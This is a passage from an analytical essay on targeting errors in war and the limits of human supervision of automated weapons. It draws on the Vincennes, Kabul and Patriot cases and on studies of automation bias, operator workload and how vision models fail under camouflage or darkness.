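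Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship and the other signs of danger remained. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system, but concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received.

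Some invented figures help separate these views. Suppose Rogers first thought a fighter and an airliner equally likely, and that 90% of attacking fighters would ignore warnings, but so would 70% of airliners with busy pilots. The silence then raises the chance of a fighter only to 56% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7)). Suppose also that 90% of airliners at that point would be climbing and 10% descending, while 10% of attackers would be climbing and 90% descending. If the two signs are independent, a correct report of a climb lowers the chance of a fighter to about 13%, while a false report of a descent raises it to 92%. Crowe's view amounts to saying that attackers climb more often than this, which makes altitude weaker evidence. But the crew treated the silence as strong evidence, although an airliner could easily have been silent too, and they believed the aircraft was descending when it was climbing,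 which was the more informative sign.

Hours after the attack, the crew of the Vincennes still incorrectly reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending. Crowe also initially told the public that the plane had been diving, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Lack of time does less to explain the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A team in Qatar had been watching the target, a white Toyota Corolla, for about eight hours.

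Three days earlier, a suicide bombing at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said in a briefing that his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some of these conflicted, but one recurring detail was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla. At 8:52 that morning, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the Americans associated with ISIS-K, and two men got out and collected a bag.

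From then on, the team interpreted what it saw as the behaviour of bombers. The car went to an office that turned out to belong to an aid organisation. At 11:19 men unloaded bags and jugs, at about the same time as a report that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon men loaded the car with items the team took for explosives. At 4:51 it pulled into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport. A man walked up to it, the team took him for an accomplice, and the missile hit at 4:53.

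Many people carry bags and jugs in and out of offices. These actions seemed incriminating mainly because the team already suspected the car, an example of anchoring and confirmation bias reinforcing each other. The initial suspicion had some basis. McKenzie still believed after the strike that ISIS-K used the compound, and attackers fired rockets from it the next day. Dawn's *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10* quotes Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who reviewed the strike, on the mistaken judgement: "It was not unreasonable. It just turned out to be incorrect."

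Said and his team interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly in the drone strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), and found no breach of the law. A reasonable mistake about a target can be lawful, so that finding is weak evidence of how well the people involved understood the situation.

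Said's team also found evidence of a child in the video two minutes before the strike, as Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports. The strike team had reported only two adults. Said acknowledged that he had weeks to study material that the strike team had to absorb in hours. McKenzie said that this "was not a rushed strike" but also that the team was under "extreme time pressure". These statements can both make sense because the team had eight hours to study the car but only about two minutes to study the courtyard. McKenzie said that the team struck then because a parked car reduced the risk to civilians, but the car being parked did not mean that nobody was standing near it.

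The team also kept its interpretation after the explosion. Its members saw a larger fireball than they expected from the missile and thought explosives in the car had caused it. U.S. Central Command later concluded that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause. Yet other analysts reported within minutes that civilians might be dead, and within three hours they assessed that at least three children had been killed, according to military documents that the *New York Times* obtained and Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed in 2021 Drone Strike* describes. The military therefore had some of the correct information long before McKenzie publicly called the strike a mistake on 17 September.

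It is unclear what would have prevented the mistake. Said thought that better communication between the people deciding on the strike and those supporting them might have raised more doubts, but might still not have stopped it. Outsiders cannot easily check his reasoning, because the Pentagon kept his full report secret. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) explains that the newspaper later won the release of 66 partly redacted pages, but these came from a different investigation. Said also warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from a "very unique" one, carried out quickly and under serious threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* questions that warning, on the grounds that his own account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole programme. Said is right that a planned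 strike allows more time for checking. But attacks under time pressure and serious threat are a large part of war, and people most need to notice changes quickly during them.

### What experienced people do well

The psychologist Gary Klein studied how experts make decisions in the field rather than in the laboratory, an approach known as naturalistic decision-making. Beginning in the 1980s, he and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about difficult incidents. The commanders usually recognised a situation as similar to ones they had met before, thought of a response that fitted, and quickly imagined how it would turn out before acting. They rarely compared a list of options. Working this way allowed them to act well in less time than a formal analysis would take.

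In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what seemed to be a kitchen fire. Water had less effect than he expected, and the living room was too hot for such a quiet fire. He couldn't say what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out shortly before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about. The lieutenant had no procedure for this, and succeeded because he noticed that events no longer matched his expectations. Someone about to approve a strike might notice a similar mismatch on seeing washing on the line at a supposed barracks. But Klein's evidence comes largely from interviews about people's memories, which cannot establish how often similar hunches are wrong.

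Some experiments suggest that experience helps. In the traffic-stop study, experienced officers were much more likely than trainees to see the gun. In a 2007 version of Correll and colleagues' shooting task, police officers were faster and more accurate than civilians. The civilians required less certainty before shooting Black men. The officers did not, although race still affected how quickly they responded. Training and practice did not remove the stereotype, but they seem to have limited its effect on the decision about whether to shoot.

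People on the Vincennes also showed good judgement in the Gulf on 3 July 1988. One man jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had told his superiors that he intended to fire at 20 miles, and they had agreed provided that he warned the aircraft first. He waited until it was about ten miles away, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Fogarty credited him with appreciating how serious the consequences would be. The delay gave the crew more time to recognise the airliner, but they became more certain that it was a fighter.

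The crew of another American warship, USS Sides, about 18 miles to the east, interpreted the same flight better. Two of them judged it was carrying pilgrims and said they had reported this to the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it. Their captain saw that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet. He considered how close it would come to his ship, how dangerous an F-14 would be to a ship, the lack of radar signals and what earlier flights had done. He concluded that it was not a threat and turned his attention to another aircraft. The comparison is not entirely fair to Rogers, because the airliner was heading towards the Vincennes rather than the Sides, and he was in the middle of a gun battle. Still, people with similar training could reach the right answer from information available at the time.

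In 2009, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on biases, agreed that expert intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. War often fails to meet either condition. Fogarty noted that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean, not for a narrow gulf crossed by airliners. He recommended exercises in which some target drones would fly like commercial aircraft. Experience even misled Rogers. He had seen that airliners usually kept to the middle of their air corridor, so he found it suspicious that this one was three or four miles off the centre line, although it never left the 20-mile-wide corridor.

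### How far laboratory findings apply to combat

Laboratory shooting tasks could make people's judgement look better or worse than it would be in combat. Participants see a stranger for a moment and must decide without intelligence reports, colleagues or any chance to wait. A soldier who has these might make fewer mistakes. But participants know that nobody will shoot back, they have usually slept, and they haven't just lost a friend. The Ranger and SEAL results suggest that the stresses of combat would impair their judgement further. Soldiers therefore probably make the same kinds of mistakes as participants, but the rate may differ.

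The cases have the opposite weakness. They come from real combat, but investigators studied these attacks because they had gone wrong, and knew the outcome from the start. Correct decisions not to fire do not routinely lead to inquiries. Fogarty recorded that at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single air traffic control centre in Oman in one week of July 1988, and American warships in the Gulf let airliners pass every day. Most of those flights would have been easy to identify, so they do not provide a useful error rate either. A fair rate would have to cover difficult cases in which people held fire as well as those in which they attacked, and armed forces seldom publish the necessary records.

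## What happens when a person supervises a machine?

In a fast battle, armed forces usually give people decision-support systems or put them in charge of autonomous weapons, and rely on those people to catch the machines' mistakes.

Suppose software wrongly labels 10 out of every 1,000 civilian vehicles as military, and a person who reviews the labels catches nine of those 10 mistakes. That leaves one vehicle in danger. This result assumes that the reviewer examines each vehicle as carefully as they would without the software, that the reviewer and the software do not both misread the same blurred image, and that there is time to step in. If the reviewer simply accepts the labels, all 10 mistakes get through, and the commander may wrongly believe that somebody has checked them.

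### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong output, for example by approving a strike on a school bus that the software has labelled a troop carrier. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning, for example by not looking for civilians when the software hasn't flagged any.

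People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject output they should trust. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew, they say, rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of the aircraft as an airliner. The Navy's inquiry only partly supports this reading, because the crew overlooked correct altitude data more than they overruled a correct identification.

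Better machines can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking a reliable machine less often is partly sensible, since there are fewer mistakes to find, but it becomes dangerous when the machine stops being reliable.

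Some invented figures show why. An early version of a targeting aid is wrong in 10% of cases, and its wary users catch 80% of the mistakes, which leaves uncaught mistakes in 2% of cases. A later version is wrong in only 1% of cases. Its users relax and catch only 20% of the mistakes, but uncaught mistakes still fall to 0.8% of cases, so relaxing looks harmless. Then the enemy starts using civilian trucks, and the aid is again wrong in 10% of cases. If its users still catch only 20% of the mistakes, 8% of cases will end in an uncaught mistake, four times as many as with the early version.

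Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, responded to advice in a military task. Participants had to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft. In most of these rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

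Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so more often when the task was harder and when the adviser was said to be well tested. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. People who knew a little about AI seem to have trusted it more than beginners or experts.

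Switching does not necessarily show automation bias, though. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given them 2.5, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The advice was also wrong about half the time. No army would knowingly use such an unreliable aid, and participants had little chance to discover that it was unreliable.

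In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were no older than 25. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI, they estimated that when the AI gave wrong advice in one of the easier rounds, a cadet had an 8% chance of switching to it, compared with 18% for a civilian. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer if they were told the adviser was well tested, but this made almost no difference to the civilians.

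This is encouraging, and military education may explain it, but the experiment cannot establish that. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, so the cadets had much better judgement of their own to rely on, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove such a large difference. The civilians had also taken the test three years before the cadets did. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so researchers know very little about how the experienced officers who approve real strikes respond to such advice.

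The cadets did not seem better at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The cadets' figure covers 516 trials, close to the roughly 524 easier rounds in which they should have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). It therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change.

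Algorithm aversion can still matter in an attack, because someone who overrules the software's correct warning that a vehicle is civilian may kill the people inside. Someone who rejects a correct recommendation to strike usually loses only a military opportunity.

The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Yet these errors are the main risk for a supervisor who spends hours waiting for something to go wrong.

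### Rare failures and sudden takeovers

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They had learned to stop searching sooner, which makes sense if nearly every image is harmless. A person supervising a weapon that is nearly always right has the same reason to stop looking.

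A supervisor who notices a failure may no longer understand the situation well enough to deal with it. In a 1995 study by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend or make choices. Some participants kept more control over the decisions than others. When the program failed, those who had left the decisions to it understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves. The loss was smaller for those who had shared the decisions with the program. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working with information to passively watching it.

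The time people need to take over also varies greatly. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) put 26 drivers in a simulated self-driving car and asked them to take control when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A designer who allowed only for the average driver would leave the slowest far too little time. A weapon's supervisor has more to work out than a driver on a clear road, because stopping the right strike requires knowing what the weapon is aiming at and who is nearby.

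Taking over from a colleague can cause similar problems. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, a ship of the same class as the Vincennes, fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to their carrier. One missile hit a jet, and its crew ejected. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Navy investigators found that the ship's commanding officer had "low situational awareness". The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift changed in the ship's combat information centre while the jets were returning. Rushed training and failed equipment also contributed, so the shift change was at most part of the explanation. Still, anyone who had just come on duty would have had to work out which aircraft were friendly while they were already approaching.

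### Do people and machines do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did the same task. To compare results across different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

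On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Most of the results concerned decisions between fixed options, where this loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27). Approving a target is also a decision of this kind.

The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. If people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on what they achieved alone (g = 0.46). If the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks:

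| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People working with the AI judged four fewer of every 100 hotel reviews correctly than the AI did alone, so they must have rejected more of its right answers than its wrong ones. With the birds, people usually knew when to trust their own judgment. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on advice. This is plausible, but their analysis did not test it directly.

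If the same pattern holds for targeting, a supervisor helps most when they understand the situation better than the software does. In war, whether they do can change within minutes. Software may be better than a person at recognising tanks in open desert but worse once the tanks are parked among farm machinery. The supervisor would then have to notice the change and start overruling advice that had been right until then.

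The loss in accuracy is also an imperfect measure of civilian harm, because it counts wrongly approved and wrongly rejected targets equally. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are lawful and 10 are not. A supervisor who can only reject proposals rejects six of the unlawful targets but also 20 of the lawful ones. The number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 76 (70 lawful targets approved and six unlawful ones rejected), but the number of unlawful strikes also falls, from 10 to four. That could be an improvement in an attack on a city, but 20 wrong rejections could be disastrous for a ship defending itself against missiles.

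The right comparison also depends on which options are available. If law or policy forbids leaving a decision to the machine, the relevant comparison is between people with AI and people without it, and on average people did better with it. If the machine may decide alone, a commander also needs to know whether it would do better that way.

The experiments have other limits as a guide to war. They tested groups such as doctors, students and online workers, and the results varied widely between studies. The AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. As AI improves, it will probably outperform people at more tasks, and adding a person tended to reduce accuracy on tasks where the AI was already better. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, so adding information to the screen may not be enough to make supervisors better informed.

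### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft by mistake, killing three military aircrew. A Patriot crew that mistakes a friendly jet for a missile could make the same mistake about a civilian airliner.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at it. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot shows its computers' conclusions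 as icons, so the crew saw the aircraft already labelled as a missile. The battery sent a coded query to the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and did so.

The board found problems with both the Patriot unit and the aircraft. Patriot's computer used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, based on such missiles from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about, most likely caused by a power failure. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only through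 a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture.

The crew therefore had very little to check the computer against. The aircraft's failure to reply must have seemed to confirm that it was hostile, but the computer had already used that failure as one of its criteria for labeling the aircraft. Anyone who treated the label and the failure to reply as separate evidence was counting the failure to reply twice.

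The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. That is easier to say in hindsight, because waiting could have killed the crew if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

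American investigators attributed the misidentification to the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), they concluded that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes. People were fully involved in this decision, and their training and procedures led them to accept the computer's identification.

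The second aircraft was an American F/A-18, shot down near Karbala on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery reported the jet as an Iraqi missile to a command centre, which also recorded its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The command centre ordered the battery to launch two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The published summary does not explain why the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile.

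Three groups of people took part in that decision, but they were three separate safeguards only if their mistakes were independent. If two batteries each mistook an aircraft for a missile once in 100 times, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about the same aircraft only once in 10,000 times. But if they had the same cause, such as similar software confused by the same flight path, both batteries could be wrong almost once in 100 times. Agreement between the batteries would then be much weaker evidence than the operators thought.

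The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that real targets had been rare. In 30 days Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Suppose Patriot detected all nine missiles and misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile. It would produce about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. If it misclassified one flight in 1,000, it would produce 41 false alarms, and more than four in five warnings would be wrong. A crew that doesn't know how few of the objects in the sky are hostile can therefore trust a very accurate system too much.

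The panel said Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions in Iraq. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which it said would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to fix its encrypted identification system and create safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British recommendations included checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and changing the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was implementing them.

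Giving operators more control adds checks that could lead to deaths when many missiles arrive together. The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because units engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage or casualties. The panel still wanted more human control, since it expected future crews to face missiles and aircraft at the same time. But a crew with more control and the same screen, codes and training could easily have made the same decision about the Tornado.

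### Is there enough time to step in?

Even a supervisor who is alert and well informed can stop a strike only if:

noticing + assessing + deciding + link delay < time before impact

The link delay is the time the picture takes to reach the supervisor plus the time an order to abort takes to reach the weapon. Suppose a family walks towards a vehicle that a weapon is about to strike. The supervisor needs 5 seconds to notice them, 10 to assess whether they will be in danger and 5 to decide, and the link adds 2, for a total of 22 seconds. If the family appears 30 seconds before impact, the order arrives with 8 seconds to spare, but if they appear only 15 seconds before, it arrives 7 seconds too late. In practice the order must arrive slightly before impact, because the weapon needs time to turn away.

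A longer warning period makes a large difference. If the family is equally likely to appear at any moment between the weapon's selection of the target and the impact, the chance that they appear too late for the supervisor to save them is 22 seconds divided by the length of that period:

| Time from selection to impact | Chance that the change comes too late |
|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 100% |
| 30 seconds | 73% |
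| 1 minute | 37% |
| 5 minutes | 7% |

A faster connection would help only a little, because the person accounts for most of the delay. With no link delay, the figure for one minute would fall from 37% to 33%.

These figures are invented. A good operator might need half as long, but many would need longer, especially if they had not been following that weapon closely. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor has nothing else to do, which is unlikely if one person is responsible for several weapons.

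### How many weapons can one person supervise?

A supervisor's workload is the time needed to handle alerts divided by the time available. Suppose one person supervises 20 weapons. Each weapon raises an alert every 10 minutes on average, perhaps because it has found a possible target or lost sight of one, and each alert takes 45 seconds to handle. The supervisor then needs 20 × 45 = 900 seconds to handle 10 minutes of alerts but has only 600, so the workload is 900/600, or 1.5 times what one person can do.

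The backlog then grows until the attack ends. After an hour, the supervisor has received 120 alerts and dealt with 80. The other 40 would take another half hour, and many of the strikes they concern would be over by then.

With eight weapons, the alerts demand 360 seconds out of every 600, a workload of 0.6. The supervisor is free 40% of the time, which sounds comfortable. But alerts do not arrive at convenient intervals. If they arrive at random, about 60% of them will come while the supervisor is busy with another. If each takes exactly 45 seconds, queueing theory gives the average wait as:

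45 × workload / (2 × (1 − workload))

At a workload of 0.6, an alert waits about 34 seconds on average before the supervisor turns to it. Dealing with it takes another 45 seconds, so the supervisor finishes about 79 seconds after the alert appears, which is too late if impact is a minute away.

| Weapons | Workload | Average wait before the supervisor starts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 10 seconds |
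| 8 | 0.6 | 34 seconds |
| 12 | 0.9 | about 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 20 | 1.5 | keeps growing |

The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently, which is optimistic. If fog drifts over the area, the enemy starts jamming, or shelling drives people out of a town, all eight weapons may raise an alert at almost the same moment. The supervisor would then take more than five minutes (7 × 45 seconds) to reach the last one. Average workload is therefore a poor guide to whether someone can cope with a sudden change.

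These delays are most dangerous with weapons that strike unless someone stops them, because people may die while an alert is still in the queue.

Supervisors are also unlikely to let alerts pile up while they check each one properly. To keep up with 20 weapons, they would have to spend no more than 30 seconds on each alert and take no breaks. The easiest way to save time is to accept the machine's recommendation, so an overloaded supervisor is likely to show automation bias even after good training. Reports of very short approval times in Gaza raise the same concern.

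Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that a person's role changes from control to command as they take charge of more robots and the robots become more autonomous. They compare this with mission command, a military approach in which leaders set the purpose and limits of an operation and trust subordinates to work out the rest. This is a realistic description of someone in charge of 20 weapons, but a commander can delegate to a lieutenant partly because the lieutenant understands why the order was given and may notice when it no longer makes sense. Hepworth and colleagues think machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. A person who cannot deal with alerts in time has to rely on limits set before activation, and so on having foreseen the change.

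## Do machines cope better when conditions change?

If one person cannot handle the alerts from 20 weapons in time, the weapons could instead deal with more of the changes themselves. Machines can react very fast to changes that their designers prepared them for, but they are much less dependable at recognising that something nobody prepared them for should stop an attack.

The attack on the Grdelica railway bridge involved both abilities. Software watching the crew's video might have spotted the train in a fraction of a second and, if enough time remained, steered the first bomb away. But somebody would first have had to anticipate a train, teach the software to recognise one and program a response.

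### Fast reactions to expected changes

Air defence is the clearest case for machines. Suppose a ship detects a missile 5 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. The missile will hit in about 17 seconds, less than the 22 seconds that the supervisor in the earlier example needed to stop a strike. A computer can track the missile, predict its path and fire within that time. Tanks have even less time, because a rocket fired from 150 metres away at the same speed arrives in half a second.

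The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) lists defences of both kinds among existing autonomous weapons, and cites a survey that found 49 such weapons. Most use fairly simple sensors and software, which can be enough because armed forces mainly use them against incoming projectiles, at sea or around bases, and usually switch on the autonomous mode only for limited periods. Very few civilian objects fly straight at a warship at 300 metres per second, as a missile can. Patriot's record in Iraq fits this pattern. It dealt well with ballistic missiles but badly with returning friendly aircraft.

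Drone racing is a more direct comparison because people and machines fly the same course. New Atlas' *For the first time, AI dominates humanity's best in a real-world sport* reports that Swift, a drone developed by the University of Zurich and Intel, beat three champion pilots in a Zurich hangar. MonoRace, a drone from Delft University of Technology, then beat human pilots at a 2025 championship in Abu Dhabi. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* notes that MonoRace's makers did not control the track. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that MonoRace flew two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds, beating the times of three former world champions. It weighed less than a kilogram, had one camera, and sent commands to its propellers 500 times a second.

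At the next championship, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot MinChan Kim narrowly beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which had set the event's fastest autonomous lap at 12.032 seconds, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). The Arabic-language report in Khaleej Times says that Kim and the drone had four wins each when the drone hit a gate in the deciding race and could not recover. A researcher from the drone's team said that Kim, unlike their drone, could recover from a crash. She added that unfamiliar lighting could affect the drone's camera and that turbulence from another drone could make it lose control. Swift had a similar weakness, and its performance dropped as soon as the lighting in the hall changed slightly, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua.

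These races show that a small machine can match or beat the best people at a fast task with a clear goal. They provide little evidence about how well machines choose targets, because the gates do not move and nobody disguises them.

Machines can also combine more information than a person can follow. On the Vincennes, the Aegis system recorded the airliner's climb correctly while crew members reported a descent. Hua (2020) argues in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* that learning systems could process large amounts of data quickly and adapt to uncertain surroundings, and that requiring a person to approve each attack might therefore sometimes make compliance worse.

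Different sensors can also compensate for each other's weaknesses. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) combines heat images with images that record many bands of colour and the orientation of light waves. Its 3,726 samples include metal and plastic tanks, which might look the same in an ordinary photograph. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) notes that ground robots can supply another view when bad weather degrades a drone's.

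As with the two Patriot batteries, agreement between sensors is strong evidence only if their mistakes are independent. Adding sensors therefore helps least when a civilian object actually resembles a military one. If a farmer's truck has the same shape and engine as an army truck, a camera and a heat sensor will probably make the same mistake.

### Distribution shift

Engineers train a recognition model by giving it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match the ones supplied. They usually do not specify which features matter, so the model may rely on any pattern that worked in those pictures, such as muddy ground around tanks. If the tanks move onto a paved road, that pattern no longer helps.

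Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Sometimes the objects look different, for example because of snow or because soldiers have tied branches to them. Better cameras can help with the branches. Sometimes the objects look the same, but there are more civilian vehicles and fewer tanks. Sometimes the same appearance has a new meaning, as when an army returns a requisitioned bus to its owner, a change that better cameras can't detect.

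Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured how camouflage affects a model that detects military vehicles. They trained the model on 360 pictures of 15 types of vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 pictures of seven of those types with camouflage. They also tried adding training pictures in which an image-editing model had put camouflage on the original vehicles. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both whether the model names a vehicle correctly and how accurately it marks the vehicle's position.

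| Vehicles in the test | Trained without camouflage | Trained with artificial camouflage added |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Branches and other foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multispectral camouflage | 75.4 | 70.9 |

The extra training recovered a large part of the loss without making the model worse on ordinary vehicles. But the developers had to know which camouflage to prepare for. The editing model could not produce realistic multispectral camouflage, which is designed to fool several kinds of sensor, and the extra pictures did not help there. The score fell slightly, though this could be chance, since scores varied by several points between training runs. Editing software that Stein and colleagues had adapted with a few real examples did better, and one version reached 79.8.

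Most of the vehicles were still clearly visible in these close-up pictures, and the model's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Confusing one tank with another matters if one of them is friendly, but it does not endanger civilians the way confusing a tank with a tractor does.

Accuracy can vary even more on real war footage. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran one unchanged model on vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It classified 88% of the vehicles correctly in one video, 81% in another and 45% in the third. They attribute the variation to video quality. The test used 289 vehicle images in total, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a difference this large would matter to anyone deciding where to use the model.

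The ICRC's 2019 report distinguishes reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, or how well someone can tell what it will do in a particular situation. A commander who knew only the model's average accuracy across the three videos would have a measure of its reliability. To predict its performance that afternoon, they would also need to know which video the conditions would resemble. Alblas and colleagues point out that nobody can test every possible image, so developers must judge models on a limited sample.

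Machines cope well with some changes in conditions and fail almost completely under others. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three models that search drone pictures for people who need rescuing, using pictures edited to imitate rain, smoke, darkness and other conditions. On one of the two sets of pictures, simulated rain reduced the number of people the models found by at most 11% compared with clear weather. When they reduced the light to about 4.5% of the original, which they compare to dim dusk rather than night, all three models found nobody. In 300 real night pictures, the models found 2 of 759 people.

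The conditions that would cause trouble were also hard to predict. Smoke and dust reduced picture contrast by almost the same amount, yet one model found 39% of the people in heavy smoke and only 6% in heavy dust. Training on moderately dark pictures helped somewhat with darker artificial ones, but not with real night pictures.

The study, by authors at an American high school, concerns ordinary cameras and rescue work. A weapon with a heat sensor could do much better in the dark. The study's most important finding for an attack is that the failure produces no warning, since the model returns an unmarked picture both when a street is empty and when it cannot detect the people there. Software that checks for civilians before a strike could therefore report that a street with people in it is clear.

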